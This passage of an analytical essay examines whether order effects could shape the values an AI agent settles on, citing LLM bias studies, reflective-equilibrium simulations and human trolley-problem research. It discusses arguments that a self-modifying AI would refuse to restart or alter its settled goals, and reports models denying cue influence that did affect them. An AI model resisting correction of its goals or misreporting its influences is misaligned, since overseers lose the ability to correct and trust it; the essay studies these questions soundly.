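The trend is clearer when questions have a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through all four positions in a large multiple-choice test and compared each model's accuracy across them. The gap between the best and worst positions averaged 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement therefore came between the two Qwen models, well below the frontier. Models that reasoned at length before answering had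 almost no gap, but without that reasoning GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

Order affects a model's answer less when the model knows the right one, but a value conflict may have no right answer. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (ICLR 2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied how the order of evidence affects models' evaluations and found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors.

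A model that can identify the relevant reason may still reach a verdict that depends partly on the order of the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original piece of research with a version that had a methodological flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases. Yet when it chose the original in only one of the two orders, the reasons it gave for that choice identified the real flaw 92% of the time.

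Greater capability should therefore help most with conflicts that depend on facts or on reasoning the agent can check. For example, an editor who learns that a friend wants blunt criticism no longer has to choose between candour and kindness. If a conflict remains after the agent knows all the facts, there is less reason to expect greater capability to remove the influence of order.

### Many contexts

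A change of order that matters in one context may hardly matter over thousands. Suppose each context shifts an agent's score for candour over kindness by 0.1, upward or downward with equal probability. If the contexts are independent, the average shift over *n* of them has a standard deviation of

0.1 / √*n*.

For 10,000 contexts this is 0.001, so the accidents of order in each context almost entirely cancel out.

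In practice, order can change individual answers while barely affecting the combined result. In one study in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared political statements in pairs, and reversing the order changed the winner in about 8.8% of pairs. But when the researchers combined the comparisons into a score for each statement, the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that for 25 to 30% of the questions on a law school admission test, shuffling the answer options changed whether small models answered correctly. Their overall accuracy barely changed because right answers became wrong about as often as wrong answers became right.

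Now suppose that every context begins with the same standing instructions, which list candour before kindness, and that this order always raises the score for candour by 0.1. The average over 10,000 contexts will also be 0.1 too high. Over the same number of contexts, random shifts of 0.3 would give the average a standard deviation of only 0.003, while a consistent shift of just 0.01 would still move it by 0.01. A consistent order therefore matters more for long-run goals than large effects in single conversations.

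Some of the shift can remain even when the contexts differ. If the random shifts of 0.1 in any two contexts have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average over 10,000 contexts is about 0.01, ten times as large as with independent contexts. Adding more contexts hardly reduces this standard deviation. Shared notes could create such a correlation, because an early verdict would influence every context that loads it.

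The effect of a shared order could also be hard to notice. A thousand copies of an agent that faced the same conflicts in the same order might all reach the same goals, even if a different order would have led them all to other goals. Agreement among such copies is therefore weak evidence that order does not matter.

Averaging also helps only if the agent combines its verdicts. If it settles a conflict permanently in a single context, it keeps whatever shift that context produced.

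Averaging over both orders may also hide a real preference. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) imagine a model that values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It always chooses the first option, so the average is a tie even though the model values B more. If its choices are somewhat random, B wins more often overall, which reveals the preference.

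They found this pattern when three small models compared paint colours for a child's room. With almost no randomness in their answers, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time, whatever colours were in it. With more randomness, a preference between the colours appeared in eight of the twelve cases (three models at four levels of colour quality). Asking a question in both orders therefore does not always reveal what a model prefers.

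### Borderline items and central values

In Huang's formula, a push reverses a model's usual verdict only when the model's stance is close to neutral. An order effect on one question may therefore be better evidence of how close to neutral the model was on that question than of the rest of its values.

*AMEL* supports this. When Temkit asked each question ten times without any history, the models usually gave the same answer every time. Adding a history shifted answers by *d* = −0.36 on questions where they had been close to evenly split, compared with −0.15 where they had been unanimous. The effect also varied by subject, with the most common answer changing in about 29% of cases for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit suggests that this is because "production-ready" is a vaguer standard than the other two.

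However, consistent answers do not guarantee stability. GPT-4.1 Nano was shown a comment that called parents irresponsible for not vaccinating their children. It rejected the comment all ten times when it saw the comment alone, but approved it all ten times after ten turns of mostly "no" answers.

A central value may be harder to move because many other judgments depend on it. If the editor decided that candour hardly matters, this would also affect how they write references, review books and answer questions about their own mistakes. Suppose twenty such judgments each add 0.1 to the case for candour. Together they add 2, so a single push of 0.2 toward kindness would not outweigh them. But if the same push affected each of the twenty judgments, it could reverse all of them. Having many dependent judgments therefore protects a value better from isolated order effects than from one that always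 pushes in the same direction.

A conflict between central values can also be close, as when the editor cares deeply about both candour and kindness and gives them almost equal weight. A small influence could then decide between them and affect many later choices. Much less depends on most of Temkit's borderline items, such as whether an angry customer's demand for a refund is an appropriate comment. If order changes the model's verdict on that comment, it suggests that the comment was a close call for the model, but not that candour and kindness are closely balanced.

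## Deliberateness: being swayed by an earlier answer and choosing what to value

Carryover happens without a deliberate choice. In Armstrong's conversations, a one-word answer shifted the next one without any instruction to be consistent. Theorists describe goal consolidation as something an agent does on purpose, when it notices that its values conflict, thinks about what to do, and changes itself. Such an agent could presumably also notice that its verdicts depend on the order of its questions, and correct for it. If so, order effects in a model that isn't reflecting may tell us little about such an agent.

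This objection works even if the agent is subject to order effects, as long as it treats them as errors. It would have a good reason to, because a change in order hardly ever justifies a change of mind the way new facts about a case can. Wasson and colleagues accept that a model may reasonably rank its moral principles differently when the cases differ, but they call inconsistencies between presentation orders "more objectively undesirable".

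### Shuffling the cases

A software agent can use resets to come close to forgetting a question and considering it afresh, which a person cannot do. It could present the same conflicts in different orders across many new contexts and compare the results.

How much this helps depends on the conflict. The earlier agent with four options prefers D to A, but its other preferences all fit the ranking A, B, C, D. It can settle its six preferences one at a time in 720 different orders. Of these, 348 lead to A, B, C, D, which is the smallest repair. The other 372 lead to four other rankings, none of which results from more than 116 orders. An agent that tried every order and adopted the most common result would therefore find the smallest repair, even though more than half of the orders lead to a different ranking.

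In the A, B, C cycle, the six possible orders produce three different rankings, each twice, so shuffling does not settle which ranking is right. The agent learns that order was determining the result, but not what should determine it instead.

### Two methods that ignore order

The agent could also use a method that doesn't depend on order. niplav compares two such methods. One looks for the ranking that needs the fewest changes, which leaves the A, B, C cycle in a three-way tie.

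The other method, Hodge decomposition, separates the part of a set of preferences that consistent scores can explain from the part that goes round in circles, and keeps only the first. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with strength 1. The method looks for scores *a*, *b* and *c* whose differences match these strengths as closely as possible, by minimising

(*a* − *b* − 1)² + (*b* − *c* − 1)² + (*c* − *a* − 1)².

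The three differences always add up to 0, but the strengths add up to 3, so no scores fit exactly. The best fit makes all three scores equal.

This kind of tie supports the objection better. Equal scores form a consistent utility function, and an agent indifferent between A, B and C has no reason to pay for swaps among them. It has resolved the cycle without a winner being determined by order. If it has to act, it can choose at random without committing itself for the future.

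However, the two methods can disagree. For the agent with four options, again with equal strengths, Hodge decomposition scores A and B at 0.25 each, and C and D at −0.25 each. This makes the agent indifferent between A and B, although it used to prefer A. The fewest-changes method keeps that preference. An agent that wants to remove the influence of order therefore has to choose a method, and the choice affects what it ends up valuing.

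Question order can also affect the ranking by changing the preferences that go into it. Suppose that, in the three-option cycle, earlier questions raise the strength of A over B from 1 to 1.3. The scores are then 0.1 for A, 0 for C and −0.1 for B, so the agent ranks them A, C, B. This keeps its preference for A over B but reverses the other two. To prevent this, the agent would have to measure its preferences in shuffled orders as well.

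Limited computing power could also make order matter again. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. niplav shows that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly once there are many options. Hodge decomposition is much faster, but an agent that preferred the fewest-changes method might have to take shortcuts whose results could depend on order, such as settling conflicts one at a time.

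Still, the ties that remain may be fairly harmless. niplav proves that if an agent prefers everything in one group to everything in another, the fewest-changes method always preserves that preference. Suppose ten three-way cycles are stacked in levels, and the agent prefers every option on a higher level to every option on a lower one. The method then returns 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tied rankings, but none of them moves an option to a different level. Order could therefore decide many minor choices within levels without affecting the major choices between them. It would matter much more if the agent's most important values formed a cycle.

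### Standards with a history

The main reply to the objection is that an agent needs standards to correct itself, and those standards may depend on its history. Two agents could each reason carefully by their own standards and reject different methods. An agent that first learned to value changing as few preferences as possible might reject Hodge decomposition because it overturns too many, while one that first learned to value closely matching the strength of its preferences might reject the fewest-changes method because it ignores strength.

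On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will use its current preferences to decide what its future preferences should be. One example is curiosity, which they describe as a rough substitute for calculating the value of new information. An AI that could do this calculation explicitly might discard the impulse, unless it had become fond of curiosity for its own sake. This suggests an order effect, though they don't present it as one. Whether an agent keeps its curiosity might depend on whether it grew attached to it before examining it.

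The argument explains how early differences could last, but the evidence that this happens is thin. People who trace their philosophy to a childhood thought cannot check what they would have become without it. The argument also applies to any small difference in an AI's early thoughts, whether or not it involves order.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the more general point that some properties of a self-modifying AI can take several forms, and the AI would want to keep whichever one it had. Goals are the standard example. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want those people to die. Likewise, an AI that wanted to make paperclips would refuse a change that made it stop wanting to make them.

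The entry contrasts such properties with ordinary defects, such as playing poker badly or misunderstanding general relativity, which we can expect an AI to fix as it becomes more capable. We can't expect it to fix a goal that looks wrong only to us. The entry says the same of decision theories and prior probabilities, so the point applies to how an agent reasons as well as what it wants.

Order dependence may begin as an ordinary defect and end as something the agent protects. Suppose the agent in the A, B, C cycle has settled on the ranking A, B, C, and values the three outcomes at 2, 1 and 0. It realises that another order would have produced another ranking, and considers starting again with a random order. It would then end up pursuing A, B or C with equal probability. By its present values this is worth

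(2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1,

compared with 2 if it stays as it is. It will therefore refuse to start again, unless it cares enough about not having arbitrary goals to make up the difference. Some people do seem to care about this, and developers might train an AI to care too. Otherwise, correction has to come before the agent settles, when it may still be bad at reflecting.

A commenter on the Arbital entry suggests avoiding the problem by building an AI that defers to the judgments humans would reach on reflection. The order in which the AI met its own conflicts would then matter less, though the order in which people met theirs might matter more. Someone replying to the comment doubts that this solves the problem, because an AI that learned to predict human approval might generalise well in training and still fail on an unusual case its designers had never considered.

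Appealing to ideal conditions may not give the agent a standard that is independent of its history. Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value under such conditions, which might include knowing all the relevant facts. Someone still has to specify the conditions and decide which changes of mind count as learning and which as manipulation. Suppose our editor could read letters from writers who were grateful for harsh reviews and memoirs by writers who gave up because of them. Whichever the editor read first might make the other look like special pleading, so the editor's conclusion could depend on the order even after reading both. If we choose the best order by the editor's current standards, the result still depends on the editor's history, and if we use an ideal editor's standards, we first need to know which editor is ideal.

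This reply concerns agents that judge changes to themselves by standards they already have, so it would be just as strong if language models gave the same answers in every order. Someone who finds it convincing has a reason, independent of carryover experiments, to accept premise 5, the claim that an agent's end state will depend on order.

### Simulated reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) mentions critics who argue that the method's results depend on the order of operations, or on choices between equally acceptable adjustments. Freivogel tested such worries by simulating a formal model.

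The simulated agent starts with commitments, such as these three:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.

It then looks for a theory. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and third commitments but contradicts the second. The agent rates each combination of theory and commitments by

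0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory explains the commitments, systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and faithfulness measures how close the agent stays to its original commitments. The agent adjusts its theory and its commitments in turn until neither changes. In this example, it adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

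This program is close to the agent described in the objection. At each step it compares all the candidate theories, or sets of commitments, before choosing one. The order in which it considers them cannot matter within a step. The path can vary only when candidates tie, and then the program follows each of them.

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two starting points for each. In 13,621 of the 26,000 cases, the agent reached at least one full equilibrium, where its theory explained all its commitments and no other combination scored higher. Of these cases, 10,440 (77%) had only one full equilibrium. Surveying the candidates therefore often led to a unique result, but ties left several possible end states in the other 23%. Freivogel expects more ties in realistic problems, which may involve over a hundred sentences.

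The starting point made a bigger difference. Among 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. Reflection still removed some initial differences. In a second set of simulations, a typical set of arguments had 870 successful starting points but only 22 equilibria. More similar starting points also tended to produce more similar results.

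These findings suggest another way for order to matter. If earlier order effects had changed an agent's stored commitments, the agent would start reflecting from a different point, and careful reflection might not remove the difference. But Freivogel chose the starting points at random, so the differences between them were usually much larger than a few shifted answers would produce.

The percentages also depend on the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested four versions and found that their behaviour depended crucially on the details of the simulation, so it draws no general conclusion about which version performs best. In all four, only a fairly small share of the states agents reached were full equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model that guaranteed an equilibrium for each individual,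 but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

An agent might also never settle, like the editor who kept restoring discarded inclinations. The online post *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises the possibility that someone's conclusions would keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

### Whether models notice and correct an influence

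An agent has to notice an influence before it can correct for it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from five families notice influences on their choices. The models chose which of two groups to save from death, and answered questions from a test of social bias and a set of everyday dilemmas. The researchers added a short cue in favour of one option, such as a user's preference or a survey result, then repeated the question with the cue favouring the other. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points.

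Some cues backfired, pushing the model away from the option they favoured. The researchers then asked the model whether anything was meant to influence its decision, and whether it had worked. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. These denials came mostly from GPT-5.2. Cues backfired much less often with DeepSeek V3.2, but when they did in the life-saving task, it admitted the effect 92% of the time.

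An agent that denies being swayed by a cue may be right about a particular trial, even if the cue changes the overall rate. If a cue raises the share of one choice from 50% to 70%, most of those choices would probably have been the same without it. But an agent that relied on such denials would miss the shift, which it could find by comparing its choices across many contexts.

Balancing the cues does not always undo their effect either. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the old. With a cue in favour of the young, it saved the young in five of eight trials. With a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight. Averaging these results would suggest the model favoured the young, the opposite of its usual choice. An agent that shuffled its questions could have the same problem if some orders changed its verdicts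 more than the reverse orders did.

In the life-saving task, reasoning before answering reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference, by about 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of examples in which someone had chosen the smaller group, both there and in the test of social bias. These examples are the closest thing in the study to carryover, because they put earlier answers in the context. The difference may be because the models, in their written reasoning, treated social pressure as something to resist and the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task.

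Thinking more made models more sensitive to previous answers, which is a problem for the objection. This sensitivity may not have been a mistake, though, since examples in a prompt often show what the user wants. An agent that knew the examples were its own earlier verdicts, in an arbitrary order, might treat them differently. Blandfort and colleagues also caution that they measured forced choices under pressure, not values.

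Models may also tend to keep an answer once they have one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how eight reasoning models continued to reason after finding an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and typically fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

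Many first answers were correct and did not need changing, which explains part of the result. The result also concerns mathematics, not values. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that an agent will undo the influence of its first verdict just by thinking for longer in the same context. Reconsidering the question in a fresh context might work better.

Training can directly reduce a model's sensitivity to order without necessarily improving its moral judgments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. Reversing the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%, and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. A future agent might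 similarly show no order effects and still have values that depend on how others presented the issues to it.

### Agents that revise their own values

Two recent studies come closer to deliberate self-modification. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet converged in every run, while GPT-4o converged in only one of nine. Convergence was most common when the models could change themselves in any way. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model.

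The models may have kept the three values because they were already in the first version of the prompt, so this may not show that different paths lead to the same values. They were also only stated values. GPT-4o kept using the same words through more than a hundred revisions, and a blinded judge could not tell the revised versions from the ones before them.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* measured performance instead. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked on a programming contest problem over 15 sessions. Four groups started with different value statements, including one that favoured openness to new approaches and one that favoured conservation, meaning proven methods and small changes. A fifth group had an irrelevant text of similar length, and a sixth was told it had no values. Each group had ten runs.

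When the statements stayed fixed, the groups' average final scores ranged from 511,544 for conservation to 571,927 for openness, a spread of about 60,400. When the agents could revise their statements between sessions, the spread fell by roughly two-thirds, to about 20,400, with openness scoring lower and conservation higher.

The agents came to perform similarly on one task, which does not show that their values converged. They were all trying to raise the same score, so they all had a reason to drop whatever lowered it. Their revised statements also became longer and more specific to the task, and the researchers did not test whether these statements would lead to similar behaviour elsewhere.

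There was also weak evidence that the starting values still mattered. Openness still had the highest average score and conservation the lowest, but each group had only ten runs, and most of the differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant. This is also evidence about starting values rather than order. Testing for path dependence would have required giving agents the same values and the same conflicts in different orders, then letting them revise their statements and comparing the results.

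## Order effects in people, who remember their answers

People show order effects too, and they remember their earlier answers, can reflect on them, and never start again from a blank context. If these effects turned into lasting values in people, that would be some reason to expect the same of an AI with memory.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

The best-known experiments use two versions of the trolley problem, much like the cases in the reflective equilibrium example. In Switch, someone can save five people by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley toward one other person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man.

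In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases like these in different orders. People who judged Push first were more likely to also condemn flipping the switch, and the order affected philosophers as much as the other groups.

In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to reduce the effect. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2, or slightly good, when it came first. It averaged 4.2, or slightly bad, when it came after Push or after Drop, a similar case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

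Half the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

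This result is evidence against the idea that reflection alone removes order effects. However, a minute and a half is little time to reflect, and each philosopher saw the cases in only one order, so the study did not test shuffling as a remedy.

The result also counts against the simple idea that people settle on a verdict early and keep it. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the main principle used to explain it, many of them presumably for years. If their first encounter with the problem had fixed their verdicts, the order in the experiment should have mattered less to them than to newcomers, but it did not.

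### From a case to a principle

An order effect on Switch changes one verdict. Order effects support an inference about goal consolidation in an AI only if order changes principles as well as verdicts on cases. For example, the editor with the friend's bad manuscript could be swayed toward candour and write one harsh review without concluding that candour comes before kindness, which would also apply to every later manuscript.

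Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by asking about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that, in the first study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

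The gap widened when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck can make someone more blameworthy. Among philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encouraged different verdicts within each pair, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both in the opposite order, even though both groups had read the same cases by then.

Schwitzgebel suspects that the order of the cases influenced many philosophers' verdicts, and that they then picked a principle to rationalise those verdicts. Jeremy Pierce, a commenter on the post, objected that drawing principles from judgments about cases may be a proper way to do ethics. Doing so is also part of the search for reflective equilibrium. If Pierce is right, people using a respectable method could carry an order effect from cases into principles, unless they later reconsidered the cases.

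But the effect on principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original effect. The confidence interval excluded a shift as large as the original 16 points. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a fair comparison, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that other changes to the questionnaire may have mattered. Still, the AI inference depends on the effect on principles, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for order effects on single cases.

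There is better evidence that considering a case can change a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015), people judged a series of short stories. In the last story, one group judged whether a surgeon may kill one person and use the organs to save five patients, which nearly everyone rejects. The other group never saw this story. Both groups then rated the principle that in life-or-death situations one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives.

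The group that had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later, the difference was still 0.59. Only 67 of the 195 participants returned, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out. People might have remembered their earlier ratings, so in a second experiment Horne and colleagues asked for the rating only after a delay. They report that people revised the principle there too.

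Six hours is too short to show whether the effect would last. The measured effect kept about 75% of its size over that period. If it continued to shrink at that rate, about 30% would be left after a day and almost nothing after a week. But the change in ratings between the two sessions was not statistically significant, so the data also fit an effect that does not fade.

The experiment also compared people who had seen a case with people who had not. A case can have a lasting influence even if it makes no difference whether it comes first or last, as with the early draws from a Pólya urn.

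### Verdicts that move and verdicts that hold

Order affects some moral verdicts more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, argue that it affects only verdicts on actions that people normally consider acceptable. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same pattern with 162 people, who judged Switch less acceptable after Push but did not judge Push more acceptable after Switch. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample, order did shift ratings of Push, but only by 0.3 points, compared with a full point for Switch.

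One explanation is that the horror of pushing someone lingers and affects the next judgment. Another is that Push draws attention to the chain of events from the action to the death, and people who read Switch next notice a similar chain there. People who read Switch first notice the chain from the action to the rescue instead. In Push that chain runs through the victim's death, so their favourable view of Switch does not carry over.

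To separate these explanations, Mihailov and colleagues replaced the people with teacups. A toy train or truck was about to break five cups, and someone could save them by diverting it toward one cup or by throwing one cup at it. When 311 people judged what the person should do, they found diverting the toy less acceptable if they had judged the throwing case first, and throwing a cup more acceptable if they had judged the diversion case first. Neither explanation predicts this, and the researchers call it a puzzle.

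For an agent consolidating its goals, the asymmetry would limit what order can do. If the agent condemns pushing in every order, then order can change only its weaker verdict, the one on the switch, and the agent will not end up approving both actions. In the teacup case, where no lives were at stake, verdicts on the same kind of sacrifice were easier to change, which suggests that a verdict may hold because of what is at stake.

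### Choices that become preferences

These experiments on order measured answers within a single sitting, but research on choice has followed people for longer. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked students to rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 and then choose between pairs, most of which they had rated equally. For equally rated pairs, students rated the destination they had chosen higher a few minutes later, and still did so about three years later. When a computer chose for them, their ratings did not shift toward the destinations it picked.

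If this is right, a choice between two equally good options can create a lasting preference. An agent that broke a tie between candour and kindness at random might likewise come to favour whichever it chose.

However, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the usual design can produce an apparent change when preferences stay the same. Suppose someone's liking is always 4.5 for Lisbon and 3.5 for Oslo, but they must rate in whole numbers and round up or down at random. Sometimes they will rate both cities 4. If they then have to choose, they pick Lisbon. When they rate the cities again, Lisbon will average 4.5 and Oslo 3.5, so the chosen city will seem to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point.

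Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having people rate items twice before choosing. The ratings still moved toward the later choices, which could not have caused the movement. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in Chen and Risen's general proof, but the Lisbon example does not depend on that proof.

Later researchers used the rate-rate-choose order as a control, or arranged choices that could not reflect existing preferences. Sharot (2010) had people choose between two destinations whose names supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed meaningless strings of letters, yet people's ratings rose for the destinations they believed they had picked. Johansson (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had chosen. They were later more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected,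 and rated it as more attractive. Misleading people this way is the closest human equivalent of inserting into a model's context an answer it never gave.

Such designs show a real effect, though a smaller one than psychologists once thought. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four controlled studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 people and found an average of 0.40.

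The three-year result is much less secure. Only 18 of the original 39 students returned, and only nine had made their choices in the first session. The other nine, the control group, made theirs after all the ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that a choice made three years later may be more or less noisy than one made on the first day, which would distort the comparison. They add that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the groups for the immediate ratings but not for the later ones. The choices were also hypothetical, and earlier research suggests that the inflated liking weakens once people experience what they chose.

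### Two weeks after a conversation

In a more recent study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

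When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it stood at 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. Between the last two ratings, both averages moved slightly further in the direction the chatbot had argued for, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are better evidence that the shift lasted two weeks than that it grew.

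This result may reflect the same kind of artefact that Chen and Risen identified. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and an unusually high or low rating tends to be less extreme the second time anyway. The average for the control scenarios barely changed, which doesn't rule out the artefact because high ratings moving down and low ratings moving up could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses did rule it out. The conversations had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

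The study measured persuasion by a chatbot's arguments, not an order effect, since nobody received the same arguments in a different order. Still, it shows that a short conversation can influence moral judgments well after it ends.

### A career of thinking about trolleys

None of these studies gave people the same value conflicts in different orders and then measured their values months later. The closest thing is a conjecture by the philosopher Mike Otsuka in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Many moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert a trolley onto a track that loops back toward the five people, even though the one person's body is what stops it. Otsuka suggests that they might have concluded the opposite if they had first encountered a looping case alongside Push instead of Switch.

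Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem to see whether the order in which an author presents the cases is correlated with the author's final view. They saw no strong relationship. This is weak evidence, because authors may not present the cases in the order they first encountered them, but it doesn't support the idea that order shapes views people have worked out over years.

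Even a clear result about people would be hard to apply to an AI, because human memory works differently. A person might forget a choice and still keep the preference it created. Some studies report this in patients with amnesia, but Izuma and Murayama point out that they used the flawed design, which would show an apparent change in preference whether or not the patients remembered their choices. A model with fixed weights can't keep a preference this way, because its earlier choices affect later ones only through what is in its context.

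A note may preserve an early verdict better than human memory does, though, for as long as the note is kept. People's memories fade and compete with new experiences, but a note that puts candour before kindness can enter every new context in exactly the same words. Changes to an agent's weights are more like human learning, except that developers can restore an earlier copy. Findings in people over six hours, two weeks or three years are therefore a poor guide to how long an early verdict would influence an AI agent.

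## Observations that would strengthen or weaken the analogy

The most direct evidence would come from giving AI agents with memory the same value conflicts in different orders and checking, many sessions later, whether their values differ. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, which would be easier with software than with people because researchers can start many identical copies.

### Opposite orders, then a shared history

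Suppose researchers start 40 copies of an agent that writes its own notes, all with empty memories. Over several sessions, each in a fresh context, every copy faces the same value conflicts, such as the editor's choice between candour and kindness, but 20 copies meet them in one order and 20 in the reverse. Each copy reaches its own verdicts and decides what to write down. All 40 then go through identical sessions that mix ordinary work with further conflicts.

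These shared sessions should follow a fixed script. Otherwise, a copy that favoured candour might get different replies from users, and its experience would no longer match the others'. The copies should also have limited space for notes. If a program loaded every note forever, an early verdict would be sure to last, so its persistence would be evidence only that the program worked.

After 1, 10 and 100 shared sessions, the researchers test every copy on conflicts it has never seen. They load its notes into a fresh context for each question, vary the format and the order of the options, and store none of the answers, so that testing does not change the memory. The distance between two copies is the average difference in their probabilities of choosing a given option. The researchers then calculate

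gap = average distance between copies from different groups − average distance between copies from the same group.

Copies drift apart even if they met the conflicts in the same order, because a chance verdict can end up in the notes. Subtracting the difference within groups accounts for this drift. If copies from different groups differ by 0.14 and copies from the same group by 0.09, only the remaining 0.05 is evidence that order had an effect. If order makes no difference, the expected remainder is zero. Copies within each group might still end up far apart, which would mean that the agent has several possible end states but chance decides among them.

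To check whether a gap is due to chance, the researchers can randomly divide the same 40 copies into two groups thousands of times and see how often a gap that large appears. They should also repeat the experiment with many sets of conflicts, because one set might contain an unusually close tie.

Testing at three points helps show whether the gap is shrinking. If it shrank by 1% per session, about 90% of it would remain after ten sessions and 37% after 100. If it shrank by 0.1% per session, about 90% would remain even after 100 sessions, and the gap could easily look permanent.

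The researchers should also test the copies before the first conflict. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated conversations between personas with assigned values. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of the personas drifted by a strict criterion, but across models the conversations distorted the group's overall distribution of values. The study used each persona's first two conversations as the baseline for drift, so it could not count a shift that had happened by then.

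### Clearing, shuffling, revising and warning

One variation on the experiment that could help explain a gap is to clear the copies' memories before testing them. If the weights are fixed, as in Tallam's planned follow-up, the gap must then be zero. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports that a simulated mood likewise showed no path dependence without stored state. With stored state, the path dependence grew as the designers gave the mood more inertia.

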